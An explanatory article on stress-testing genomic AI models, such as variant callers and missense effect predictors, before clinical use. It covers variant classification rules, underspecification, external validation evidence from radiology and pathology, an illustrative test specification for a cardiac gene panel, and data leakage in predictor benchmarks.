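# Robustness testing of genomic AI before clinical use

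## How genomic AI enters a diagnosis

Genomic AI is software trained on large collections of DNA or protein data to make predictions about genetic sequences. Some models estimate whether a sequencing machine misread a DNA letter, and others estimate how likely a changed letter is to damage a protein. Clinical laboratories use some of these estimates when they diagnose inherited disease. Robustness testing checks, before a model is used in patient care, whether it still performs well when the patients, laboratory or data differ from those its developers worked with. A single accuracy figure rarely shows this, because developers usually compute it on data similar to the model's training data.

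The human genome is about three billion DNA letters long. Each person's genome differs at four to five million places from the reference genome, the standard sequence that laboratories compare against. Geneticists call each difference a variant. Nearly all variants are harmless. When a patient has an inherited disease of a single gene, one or two variants cause it, and diagnosis is largely the search for them.

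Suppose an infant is born with glaucoma, the doctors suspect an inherited cause, and the hospital sends a blood sample to a genetics laboratory. The laboratory can use AI models at almost every step from receiving the sample to writing the report.

### From the sample to a list of variants

The laboratory extracts DNA from the blood, and a sequencing machine reads it in millions of short overlapping fragments, covering each position about 30 times. Alignment software places every fragment at its matching spot on the reference genome. Where the fragments differ from the reference, a program called a variant caller decides whether the difference is a real variant or a reading error.

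Deep learning is well established in variant calling. DeepVariant, a caller from Google, treats the stack of DNA fragments covering a position as an image and estimates the probabilities that the variant is on neither copy of the chromosome, one copy, or both. *Artificial Intelligence and Genomic Data Analysis*, a review of the field by Blaga, Mihuț and colleagues (2026), puts DeepVariant's accuracy for single-letter variants at 99.1% on Genome in a Bottle, a set of reference samples whose variants are already known. Clair3, another caller, reached F1 scores of 99.32% and 99.70% on one of those samples, depending on the sequencing machine. F1 combines the share of real variants found with the share of calls that are real. These are benchmark figures, not results on patients. Even at an F1 of 99.32%, a genome with three million single-letter variants would have about 40,000 false or missing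 calls.

Blaga and colleagues consider the evidence good enough for laboratories to build such callers into validated pipelines for single-letter variants and short insertions or deletions. They are less confident about repetitive regions and large rearrangements, and they warn that a caller trained on one sequencing platform may not work as well on another. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to. Distribution shift also arises later, for instance when a model is used for patients whose ancestry its training data barely covered. Errors at this step also affect later ones, since no later model can score a variant that the caller left out.

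### Cutting the list down

Software and analysts next discard variants too common in the population to cause a rare disease, and keep those in genes that fit the symptoms and the family's pattern of inheritance. For the infant, they would keep rare variants in CYP1B1, a gene long linked to congenital glaucoma. Much of this filtering follows fixed rules, but diagnostic companies have begun to add models that rank the remaining variants. GeneDx, a large American testing laboratory, announced one in March 2026 and claimed that it finds pathogenic variants with high recall and reduces manual review. In October, GeneDx described its use of such tools as decision support, "human-first, human-last". These models save review time because people look less closely at the bottom of the list, so reviewers can miss a pathogenic variant that the model ranks too low.

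Language models can instead start from symptoms and return a ranked list of candidate diagnoses. DeepRare, which researchers in Shanghai presented in 2025, does this for rare diseases and can also take sequencing results. Blaga and colleagues describe the use of language models and AI agents in genomic medicine as mostly exploratory, for tasks such as literature retrieval and semi-automated reporting. Some of these uses have since reached commercial laboratory software. Golden Helix (2026), a vendor, announced on 1 December a release in which AI reviews the published literature on a variant and drafts evidence for an expert to edit and approve.

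### Scoring what is left

A few dozen variants may remain after filtering, and the laboratory needs to know which of them matter. A variant effect predictor is software that scores how likely a genetic change is to damage a gene's function or cause disease. The best-known predictors score missense variants, DNA changes that swap one amino acid for another in a protein. The infant's CYP1B1 variant is a missense variant, written p.Ala237Glu because glutamic acid replaces alanine at position 237 of the protein.

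Three missense predictors recur in this literature, each trained on different data. REVEL combines the scores of older predictors, with weights fitted to variants known to cause disease and others presumed harmless. AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, builds on the protein-structure model AlphaFold and was trained to treat variants common in humans and other primates as probably harmless. ESM1b, from Meta, is a protein language model trained without disease labels.

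ESM1b's training task was to fill gaps. The developers hid some amino acids in a very large collection of natural proteins, and the model adjusted itself until it could predict the hidden ones from the rest of the sequence. To score a variant, the software feeds in the protein and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of the 20 amino acids at the changed position. The score compares two of them:

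score = log P(changed amino acid) − log P(normal amino acid)

Suppose the model gives alanine a probability of 0.60 at some position, serine 0.15 and glutamic acid 0.0006 (invented figures). A change from alanine to serine then scores log(0.15/0.60), about −1.4, and a change from alanine to glutamic acid scores log(0.0006/0.60), about −6.9. Evolution has rarely kept the second change in sequences of this kind, which is an indirect reason to suspect damage. A change can be rare in evolution and still leave a person healthy, and the score of −6.9 is not a probability of disease.

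Predictors with such different training can disagree. *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance* examined 1,092 uncertain variants in LDLR, a gene behind inherited high cholesterol, using a rule that combined REVEL with AlphaMissense. Nearly half lacked enough predictor scores to use. The rule labelled 99 of the other 578, about one in six, as conflicting.

Missense predictors do not cover the 98% of the genome that does not code for proteins, but models of DNA do. DNABERT-2 learned by filling gaps in DNA sequences, as ESM1b did with protein sequences. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learned to predict the next letter of DNA, so a user can compare the probability of a whole stretch of DNA with and without the variant. Both are genomic foundation models, which are large models trained on many DNA or protein sequences and then adapted to particular tasks.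 Both remain research tools, and *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026) still lists clinical validation among the field's future directions.

AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, was trained on laboratory measurements. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes how it takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements along them, including how active a gene is and where the cell cuts and rejoins its RNA (splicing). Software runs the model on the reference sequence and on the altered one, and the difference between the two predictions is the variant's predicted effect. A successor followed in November 2026. It also takes a tissue or cell type as input, according to the developer's own manuscript, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across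 cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues).

These outputs are molecular effects. *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that many variants measurably change a gene's activity without causing disease, and it classes AlphaGenome as a predictor of function, not of pathogenicity. Its scores can still help researchers find variants of interest. According to *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* (Constantin, 2026), a team at the Broad Institute used scores from the AlphaGenome Atlas, a free database covering all nine billion possible single-letter changes, to pick out a variant in the epilepsy gene DNM1 that creates a false splice site. Laboratory experiments then confirmed the effect.

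Whether AlphaGenome counts as a clinical tool in 2026 depends on how a laboratory obtains it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbid clinical use of the output. The company applies the same ban to the Atlas scores and to direct output from its online service, and refers commercial users to Google Cloud. Yet Golden Helix's December release lists calibrated predictions from AlphaGenome beside those from AlphaMissense. A laboratory that finds an AlphaGenome score in its software therefore needs to know how the score was obtained.

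Polygenic scores use the same sequencing data for another purpose. They add up many common variants, each with a tiny effect:

score = sum over variants of (weight × number of copies carried)

The result estimates a person's inherited risk of a common illness and would not explain the infant's glaucoma. Blaga and colleagues find the strongest evidence in cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and type 2 diabetes. They would give the AI-enhanced versions only a supporting role in risk assessment, because few studies have shown that using them changes care or outcomes.

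### How developers state accuracy

Papers on variant effect predictors mostly report two metrics, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Both summarise how well a predictor's scores separate pathogenic (disease-causing) variants from benign ones, with 1 meaning perfect separation.

For example, a model scores ten variants, two pathogenic (P) and eight benign (B), and ranks them from most to least suspicious as P, B, P, then seven more B. AUC is the chance that a randomly picked pathogenic variant outranks a randomly picked benign one. Of the 16 possible pairs, 15 are in the right order, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. AUPR is calculated by going down the list and, at each pathogenic variant, finding the share of variants so far that are pathogenic. That share is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPR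 is their average, 0.83.

If benign variants were ten times as common and the predictor stayed the same, there would be ten benign variants at every place where there was one.

| Test set | Ranking, most suspicious first | AUC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pathogenic, 8 benign | P, 1 B, P, 7 B | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 2 pathogenic, 80 benign | P, 10 B, P, 70 B | 0.94 | 0.58 |

AUC is the same for both lists, but AUPR is lower for the second because an analyst working down it meets ten false alarms before the second real finding. Patients' genomes resemble the second list far more than the first, so an AUC from a balanced test set can make a predictor look better than it is in practice. Both figures also depend only on rank order, while a laboratory has to act on the score of one variant in one patient.

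### From a score to a class

Laboratories do not report the score as the diagnosis. Most follow rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) wrote with another American professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The rules sort variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, a 2026 ACMG statement by Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, gives the range for uncertain significance as a 10% to 90% probability that the variant is the cause.

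Each piece of evidence about a variant is recorded under a code. Population evidence includes the allele frequency, which is the share of chromosomes in a population that carry the variant. If a variant is too common to explain the disease, that counts as evidence that it is harmless. Family evidence shows whether relatives with the disease carry the variant and healthy relatives lack it. Laboratory evidence comes from testing whether the altered protein still works. A computer prediction counts under PP3 if it suggests that the variant is pathogenic and under BP4 if it suggests that the variant is benign. REVEL, AlphaMissense and ESM1b are already clinical tools in the sense that ClinGen, an American consortium that curates clinical genetics, recommends score thresholds for using them this way, as *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*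 notes.

In the points version of the rules, a plain PP3 adds one point and a plain BP4 subtracts one, and stronger scores add or subtract more. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* shows that a single point can change a variant's classification. The infant's variant, p.Ala237Glu, gets four points because patients carry it together with a second disease-causing variant on the other copy of the gene, one point because it is very rare, and one from PP3. The total is six, the minimum for likely pathogenic. Without the prediction, the total would be five, and the variant would be reported as being of "uncertain significance".

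By contrast, another variant in the same gene, p.Tyr81Asn, was classified as likely benign. The prediction suggested harm more strongly than it did for p.Ala237Glu, but the variant is too common in the population to cause such a rare disease. Other evidence can overrule a wrong prediction if it exists, but there is often little of it. Mighton and colleagues note that 78% of the more than four million variants in ClinVar, the public archive of classifications, were submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most of these have been found in only one person.

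Prediction may carry more weight under the revised rules that ACMG and AMP are preparing with ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, a 2026 conference poster by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, reports a trial of the draft on 30 variants. For one missense variant labelled "predict data only", all 25 classifications were likely pathogenic. For another with the same label, all 26 were likely benign, based on a single negative point, and 42.3% of the curators disagreed with the result they had reached using the draft. The label may cover more than software scores. The draft is not in force, and ClinGen marks its calculator for the new rules as not intended for clinical use.

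### What an error costs

A woman with a pathogenic variant in BRCA1 has a high lifetime risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and many such women have their breasts or ovaries removed before any tumour appears. If the laboratory has called a benign variant pathogenic, she may lose healthy organs unnecessarily. Relatives who test negative for the variant may be falsely reassured, and the search for the real cause of the family's cancers may stop. A false PP3 seldom causes such an error alone, because the current rules don't allow a variant to be classified as "likely pathogenic" on a prediction without other evidence. The risk is mainly with variants such as p.Ala237Glu, which are one point from that threshold.

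The opposite error, classifying a pathogenic variant as benign, is harder to see. Laboratories may leave benign and likely benign variants out of the clinical report, as *Identification and Computational Analysis of BRCA1 Variants in Mexican Women* did, so a doctor has no sign that a pathogenic variant is missing. The care a patient misses as a result depends on the disease. As a rough measure, GeneDx reported in November 2026 that, in its own records, 62% of 101,390 patients with a pathogenic or likely pathogenic finding had a result that could inform treatment, surveillance or other care. The figure does not show how many patients' care changed.

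Models can also move variants into the uncertain class or fail to move them out of it. About a third of reports from multi-gene tests already include such a variant, according to Mighton and colleagues, and when laboratories reclassify one, they move it towards benign in 75% to 95% of cases. Until the variant is reclassified, the family may go through RNA studies or tests of the parents and other relatives, and a doctor may mistake the variant for the cause of the disease and treat the patient accordingly.

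## What a stress test adds to an accuracy score, and how to specify one

Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, a random share of their examples that they set aside before training. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on more data of the same kind. A stress test deliberately changes the inputs or the population to find out where the model fails.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

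D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with the same held-out accuracy are often not interchangeable. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models a developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training).

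Their simplest example is the forecasting of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate that depends on two quantities:

growth rate = β − 1/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. In an invented example, the growth rate is 0.4 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 10 and when β = 0.9 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 48% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 12%. More case counts from the same early weeks would not help a forecaster choose between the two pairs.

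D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in polygenic scores. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so developers group correlated variants into clusters and include only one from each in the score. The choice hardly affects accuracy in the training population, because the variants in a cluster carry nearly the same information there, but it matters in populations where the correlations differ.

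The team used UK Biobank, a large collection of British volunteers' genetic and health data, to build 1,000 scores for eye pressure, a risk factor for glaucoma. Each score used a different selection of variants from the clusters. All 1,000 performed similarly on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study labelled "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135 (95% interval 0.070 to 0.20), where 1 would mean the same order in both groups. A developer who picked the score that performed best on the British participants would therefore have known almost nothing about how it ranked on the non-British participants. The selection made by PLINK, a standard tool, performed slightly better than the random selections on the British participants but no better on the non-British participants.

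This is the paper's only genomic case, and it involves a simple additive score for a continuous trait. The paper does not test a variant effect predictor.

They retrained three deep-learning models designed for medical use. The first detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies, which differed only in the random seed used for the last stage of training, had similar AUCs on a standard test set of 3,712 images. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data (one-sided p = 0.007). Two copies were almost identically calibrated on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. With that camera, the same score would therefore have meant a different risk of disease depending on which copy a clinic had installed.

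The evidence from the second model, a classifier of skin conditions, is weaker. Across ten copies of the model, accuracy within single skin types varied more than overall accuracy, but small groups give noisy results anyway. To see how much variation chance would produce, the team reshuffled the skin-type labels. Accuracy varied more than chance would readily explain for only one of the four skin types tested (798 images, p = 0.03). The team calls the analysis exploratory.

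The third model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. The team trained 15 versions on data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. On the ordinary test set, the versions performed similarly, with a normalised AUPR between 34.59 and 36.61. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing and choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine, since staff take extra samples from patients they are watching closely. After these changes, performance fell and varied more between versions. Even when two versions differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or different times. In a preliminary follow-up, a model trained without the time stamps did equally well on the original test set, so depending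 on hospital routine had not measurably improved accuracy.

Some failures come from the training data rather than from underspecification. If doctors draw ink around the skin lesions that worry them, ink predicts cancer in the training photographs, and every model trained on them will tend to rely on it. Testing any one copy would probably reveal the problem. With underspecification, the copies fail differently, so D'Amour and colleagues apply a stress-test result only to the trained copy that was tested, not to its design or training method. A laboratory would therefore need to repeat the tests when a vendor releases a retrained predictor, even if the reported accuracy has not changed.

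### Evidence from radiology and pathology

Radiology researchers have often tested models on images from a source that did not supply the training data, which they call external validation. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 peer-reviewed studies that did this, covering 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, Ridley's trade-press report on the review.

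The 24% figure is more useful to a hospital than the first, which includes declines too small to matter, and chance alone would make about half of the algorithms look worse. Yu and colleagues could not pool the results into one average because the studies covered different organs, diseases and measures. They also advise caution about algorithms that did better on external data, since some of those images may have been used in training or come from unrepresentative patients.

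*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a meta-analysis, suggests that performance typically declines modestly from internal to external tests. Pooled AUC was 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones, and sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was 89% and 83%. The internal figures come from fifteen studies and the external ones from only eight, so the comparison does not track the same algorithms across settings.

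Even when the average fall in performance is modest, a single product can fall a lot. In *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues (2025) describe a tool from the company Aidoc, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that flags scans with possible neck fractures. Its sensitivity was about 89.8% in one large study and about 54.9% in a later evaluation under real-world conditions, which means it missed nearly half of the fractures in the later evaluation. Kumar and colleagues take both numbers from other publications and cite the gap as a sign that performance varies between settings.

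El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and found just 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after the development stage. Only some monitored a system in live use, and that evidence came mostly from radiology.

Pathology shows more clearly how a model can come to depend on the hospital. Its foundation models convert each small patch of a tissue image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which a simpler model then uses to make a diagnosis. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and the representation also encodes these differences. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PathoROB, a public benchmark for measuring this effect, with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres in 28 biological classes, such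 as tumour and normal tissue.

PathoROB's main measure is the robustness index. For each patch, the software finds the patches with the most similar representations. The index is high if these neighbours tend to share the patch's biological class and low if they tend to share its hospital. A model scores badly when it places a tumour closer to healthy tissue from the same hospital than to a tumour from another hospital.

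Kömen and colleagues found deficits in all 20 models they tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, cites index values between 0.463 and 0.877 from Kömen and colleagues' earlier preprint, and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute behind the study, adds that the hospital of origin could be identified from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. Correcting the colours of the images or adjusting the representations reduced such errors but didn't eliminate them.

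These benchmark results on stored images do not show how many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis. Several of the authors work for Aignostics, a company that now uses PathoROB scores to promote its own pathology model. However, independent work also suggests that differences in robustness between these models are not specific to one dataset. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), a preprint, applied a different measure to 20 models and ranked them in nearly the same order on three benchmarks (correlation about 0.90).

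Other results suggest that developers can correct a model's sensitivity to stain and scanner once they measure it. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Some foundation models held up well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), another preprint, reports that extra training raised the robustness index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Most ended near 0.9, with little loss in their ability to separate tissue types.

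### What developers of biomedical models test

Many developers publish no such measurement. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and recorded what evidence of robustness each had.

| Evidence offered | Share of models |
|---|---|
| No robustness assessment | 31.4% |
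| Consistent performance across several datasets | 33.3% |
| Tests on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Tests on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Tests on synthetic data | 3.9% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 51 models, where 5.9% is three models and 9.8% is five. A model could count in more than one row. The article's examples are mostly chatbots and image models, so the percentages may differ for models of DNA and proteins.

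Consistent performance across datasets is the most common evidence of robustness, but it is weaker than it seems because, as Xian and colleagues point out, the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown. Suppose a developer tests a missense predictor on two sets of variants drawn largely from the same public archive. Similar scores on both would be little evidence of how the predictor performs in a clinic whose patients the archive hardly covers. The comparison is informative only if the datasets differ in a known way.

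The article lists about twenty kinds of robustness, distinguished mostly by what differs between development and use. Six of them apply readily to genomic models:

| Type of robustness | What changes | Genomic example |
|---|---|---|
| Group | The part of the population | Patients of an ancestry that the training data barely covered |
| Instance | A single input, in a way that should not alter the answer | The same variant, described in a second accepted notation |
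| Longitudinal | Time | Variants that experts classified after the training data closed |
| Vendor | The instrument or procedure that produces the data | A variant caller applied to data from another company's sequencing machine |
| Prevalence-shift | How common the disease is | A predictor moved from patients with symptoms to the screening of healthy people |
| Adversarial | The input, through accidental or deliberate manipulation | A DNA sequence altered by a search for changes that mislead the model |

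A model can be robust in one of these respects and fragile in another. In the retina study, the AUCs were stable across familiar cameras but varied more on a new one. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change tested and the performance measure used.

### From a possible failure to a test

Xian and colleagues propose that developers write down these changes and measures in a robustness specification before testing. Their method has four steps. A missense predictor can illustrate them, although the article does not discuss one.

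1. Name the degradation mechanism, meaning the process that could make performance worse. Many genes produce several transcripts, which are alternative versions of the gene's message. Two laboratories may describe the same DNA change on different transcripts, and the predictor then receives a different protein sequence.

2. Name the metric to protect. For a laboratory that converts scores into evidence codes, the AUC is too indirect here. A better choice is the share of variants whose code changes, for example from PP3 (evidence for pathogenicity) to no code at all.

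3. Choose the priorities. A developer cannot test every possible change, so the specification keeps those that users are likely to meet and that could affect the result. Changes of transcript qualify, because laboratories meet them in routine work.

4. Turn each priority into a small number of quantitative tests. Here the laboratory could score 1,000 variants on two accepted transcripts each and count how many receive a different code.

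For the last step, D'Amour and colleagues describe three designs. A stratified test splits an existing test set into groups and compares the results, as in the skin study. A shifted test uses a new test set that differs from the training data in a known way, as with the photographs from the unfamiliar camera. A contrastive test alters individual inputs and compares the model's outputs before and after, as in the transcript test. In genetics, contrastive tests have the advantage that the laboratory doesn't need to know whether each variant is pathogenic, as long as the alteration should leave the answer unchanged.

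Choosing a metric also means choosing how to summarize it. An average over all cases measures overall performance, a comparison between groups shows which groups are most affected by errors, and the result for the worst group gives a lower bound on performance across groups. Xian and colleagues recommend the worst-case figure for high-risk uses.

The article gives two sample specifications, one for a pharmacy chatbot and one for software that drafts reports on MRI scans. The MRI list includes data from the four largest scanner vendors, common imaging artefacts and images that show no human anatomy. The specification also allows the software to refuse a task when the image is too poor. Neither list contains pass marks, so a developer could run every test, get bad results and still claim to have followed the specification. The article is a commentary and offers no evidence that models tested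 this way fail less often in practice. Its argument is that such testing is efficient, because limited testing time goes to the failures users are most likely to meet.

### Realistic changes and distance limits

Security researchers usually define robustness in terms of the distance between an original input and a changed one. They set a limit on that distance, such as three changed letters in a text or a small total change in an image's pixels, and search within it for an input that makes the model fail. Xian and colleagues call this a threat-based test and contrast it with their own priority-based tests. The search can uncover failures that nobody thought to list. The limit also makes the robustness claim exact, so under suitable assumptions a developer can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter the output.

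A distance limit, which caps how many letters a test may change, is a poor guide to which DNA changes matter. Changing one letter can turn a harmless sequence into a disease-causing one, so a model that changes its answer after a one-letter edit may be right. Reading a stretch of DNA from its opposite strand changes most of the letters, although the molecule is the same, and a search limited to three letters would never include that change. Xian and colleagues raise a related objection, that inputs found by such a search may be too unnatural to reflect real use.

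Priority-based tests miss problems that their designers didn't anticipate. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models under eleven clinically realistic changes to the images. A model could handle all eleven changes and still fail on one that wasn't tested, or on two that occur together. Tests of typical changes may also miss rare inputs on which a model fails badly.

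The two approaches overlap, and Xian and colleagues do not treat them as mutually exclusive. A diagnostic laboratory can reasonably start with the realistic changes, since these will occur whether or not anyone intends harm. A search for worst cases can follow if an outsider could influence the model's input. Researchers have already misled some genomic models this way in benchmark experiments.

### An illustrative specification for a cardiac gene panel

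Suppose a laboratory wants to use a missense predictor on a cardiac gene panel, a test that reads a set of genes linked to inherited heart-muscle disease and abnormal heart rhythms. The laboratory will convert each score into PP3, BP4 (evidence against pathogenicity) or no code. The specification below is an illustration, and no professional body has endorsed its hypothetical pass marks.

| Line | Condition | Metric | Pass mark |
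|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variants that experts classified after the training data closed | Likelihood ratio of PP3 | Whole 95% interval above 2 |
| 2 | Each gene on the panel, taken separately | Likelihood ratio of PP3 in that gene | Whole 95% interval above 2 |
| 3 | Patients of different ancestries | Share of benign variants that receive PP3 | Highest and lowest groups within 5 percentage points |
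| 4 | Variants that make a protein overactive, and variants that disable it | Share of pathogenic variants that receive PP3 | At least 70% for each kind |
| 5 | The same variant on a second accepted transcript | Share of variants whose code changes | At most 1% |
| 6 | The same variants, prepared with two annotation programs | Share of variants whose score changes | 0% |
| 7 | Five copies of the model, trained with different random seeds | Share of variants on which any two copies give different codes | At most 3% |
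| 8 | Inputs outside the model's scope, such as deletions | Share that the software refuses to score | 100% |

The likelihood ratio in lines 1 and 2 is the share of pathogenic variants that receive PP3, divided by the share of benign variants that receive it. A ratio of 1 would make PP3 worthless as evidence, and about 2 is the lowest ratio that laboratories' classification rules count as evidence of pathogenicity.

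Line 4 is there because different kinds of damage can cause heart disease. Some variants in SCN5A, the gene for a sodium channel in heart muscle, make the channel let through too much sodium and others too little, which leads to different rhythm disorders. A score that mainly detects broken proteins could miss the overactive ones, and an average over the whole gene might hide this.

Line 6 allows no changes, since two programs that describe the same variant correctly should give the predictor the same input. Any difference points to a software fault. Line 7 tests for underspecification directly, but only the developer can run it, because it requires retraining the model. If the developer refuses, the laboratory can still repeat the other tests at every new release.

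A worked example shows why line 2 is separate from line 1. The laboratory collects 200 pathogenic and 200 benign variants across the panel, and the predictor gives PP3 to 150 of the first and 30 of the second (invented figures):

likelihood ratio = (150/200) ÷ (30/200) = 5

The 95% interval runs from about 3.6 to 7.0, so the predictor passes line 1. One gene contributed 20 variants of each class. In that gene, PP3 went to 10 of the pathogenic variants and 8 of the benign ones:

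likelihood ratio = (10/20) ÷ (8/20) = 1.25

For this gene, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.5. Forty variants are too few to tell whether the predictor is useless for this gene or just good enough. Under the rule in the table, the gene does not pass. The laboratory could stop applying PP3 in this gene, keep applying it in the genes that passed, and test again when experts have classified more variants.

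The laboratory should set these consequences, along with the pass marks, before it sees any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to lower the mark for a gene that narrowly fails, or to drop the gene from the table. It would also need to repeat lines 1 to 4 for BP4, with the ratio reversed, because a false BP4 can help hide a variant that puts a patient at risk of sudden cardiac death.

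## Finding test variants the model has not already learned from

Line 1 of that specification calls for variants that experts classified after the model's training data cutoff. Without this condition, a stress test can make a model look less robust or more robust than it is. Suppose a predictor has an AUC of 0.95 on variants from its training data and 0.85 on new ones (invented figures). A developer who tests it on well-known variants and then on variants from a new hospital will see a drop of 0.10 and may blame the difference in patients, although the cause is that the first set overlapped with the training data. If the developer instead changes how the inputs are written but uses variants from the training data, the model may reproduce the answers it was fitted to, which will make it look more robust than it is.

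Researchers call this overlap data leakage, or circularity. Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015), in *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, distinguished type 1, where the same variants occur in the training and test data, from type 2, where the variants differ but come from the same proteins. They studied ten tools on five datasets and showed that an affected tool can wrongly rank first, even ahead of optimised combinations of tools, if the comparison ignores these overlaps. Later work has added two more routes for leakage, through the labels and through pretraining.

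### The same variant in both sets

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms on Clinically Relevant Missense Variants* measured type 1 circularity in seven predictors. All seven did notably better on a test set that overlapped with their training data than on one that did not. Their ranking also changed between the two sets, so a laboratory that chose a tool based on the overlapping set could have picked the wrong one.

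The answer can also leak in through a column of the data table. *Prostate-VarBench* (2025), a preprint benchmark for prostate cancer variants, found that a field giving each variant's clinical significance was in both the model's inputs and the target. Removing it cut accuracy from 98% to 89.9%. Some overlap remained, because AlphaMissense supplied the labels for 43.3% of the variants and also some of the inputs. For those variants, the accuracy partly measures agreement with AlphaMissense.

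Predictors that combine the scores of other predictors, as REVEL does, are harder to check. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 174 tools in *From conservation scores to language models* and found that about 30% use at least one score from a predictor trained on disease labels. One of them, MetaRNN, combines 16 scores, including REVEL's. To test MetaRNN fairly, a developer has to exclude the variants used to train MetaRNN, REVEL, and the predictors REVEL combines.

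Test variants can also be near-duplicates of training variants. Two different amino acid changes at the same position of a protein often have the same effect, so a model can predict the effect of a test variant from a training variant at that position. The test set should therefore exclude every position that occurs in the training data.

### A model that reads only the gene's name

An invented example illustrates type 2 circularity. Experts have classified 100 variants in each of two genes. A model scores each variant as the share of pathogenic labels in its gene, using no information about the variant itself.

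| Gene | Pathogenic | Benign | Score of every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| B | 5 | 95 | 0.05 |

Across both genes there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one pathogenic and one benign variant. In 9,025 of them, the pathogenic variant is in gene A and the benign one in gene B, so the order is right. In 950 pairs, both variants are in the same gene and tie, which counts as half right. The order is wrong in the other 25.

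AUC = (9,025 + 950/2) ÷ 10,000 = 0.95

If the laboratory gives PP3 to every score above 0.5, the likelihood ratio also looks excellent:

likelihood ratio = (95/100) ÷ (5/100) = 19

Within gene A, however, all variants get the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Every variant in the gene receives PP3, whether pathogenic or benign, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because calling every variant in gene A pathogenic is still right 95% of the time. A patient with a harmless new variant would get a point towards a pathogenic classification only because the variant is in gene A.

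A model can do fairly well on real data using only the share of pathogenic labels in each protein. In *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025) calculated these shares from older labels and used them to score 10,456 newly classified variants. The AUC was 0.74, about as good as the best score based on evolutionary conservation. In the preprint *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions*, Passi, Amittai and Schneidman-Duhovny (2025) cite earlier work in which such shares reached an AUC of 0.914 on ClinVar data. Their own baseline AUC for ESM1b is 0.912, though not necessarily on the same variants. Part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.914 may arise because Rastogi and colleagues took the shares from older variants and tested them on newer ones.

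The imbalance between genes is partly biological, since some proteins tolerate changes better than others, and partly reflects which genes and diseases researchers have studied. Bulloni and colleagues note that ClinVar over-represents severe diseases that begin early in life, genes with an established link to disease, and people of European ancestry. Passi and colleagues add that only about 4% of genes in ClinVar have more than five labelled pathogenic and benign variants, so most genes have too few labels for a meaningful within-gene test.

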